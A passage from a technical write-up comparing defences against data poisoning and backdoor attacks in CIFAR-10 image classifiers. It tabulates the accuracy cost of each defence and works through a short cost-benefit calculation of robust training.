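| same | Four-image mixup | same | deliberate | 92.1 | 87.5 | −4.6 | 90% to 5% |
| same | MaxUp with cutout | same | deliberate | 92.1 | 86.1 | −6.0 | 90% to 5% |
| same | DP-SGD, noise 0.01 | same | deliberate | 92.1 | 91.3 | −0.8 | 90% to 77% |
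| same | DP-SGD, noise 0.05 | same | deliberate | 92.1 | 81.6 | −10.5 | 90% to 1% |
| *Neural Attention Distillation* | Mixup on an already poisoned network | BadNets backdoor | deliberate | 85.7 | 80.3 | −5.4 | 100% to 68% |

Witches' Brew targets a single image and barely affects overall accuracy, so the accuracy changes in those rows come mostly from the defence itself. They give a rough estimate of how much the same defence would reduce accuracy with randomly corrupted training data.

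These costs undermine the common advice to use robust training whenever data may be corrupted. If corruption has lowered accuracy by $L$ points and a defence recovers a share $s$ of that loss but costs $c$ points itself, the net gain is

$$sL-c.$$

Replacing a tenth of CIFAR-10 with pure noise lowers accuracy by an estimated 0.2 points. If a defence recovered all of that loss but itself lowered accuracy as much as mixup did here, accuracy would be 0.4 points lower than with no defence. On the same assumption, the net loss would be 4.4 points with four-image mixup and 10.3 points with the stronger DP-SGD setting.

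Heavier random noise leaves more lost accuracy to recover. Kireev and colleagues measured a loss of 2.6 points from Gaussian noise of σ = 0.05 on every image. Mixup takes little compute, so it would be worth using if it recovered about a quarter of that loss. It is unknown whether it would, and the way mixup works gives little reason to expect it.

How much accuracy a defence loses also depends on the rest of the training procedure. When only 10% of one class carried the patch, mixup and CutMix both reached 95% accuracy, compared with 94% for ordinary training.
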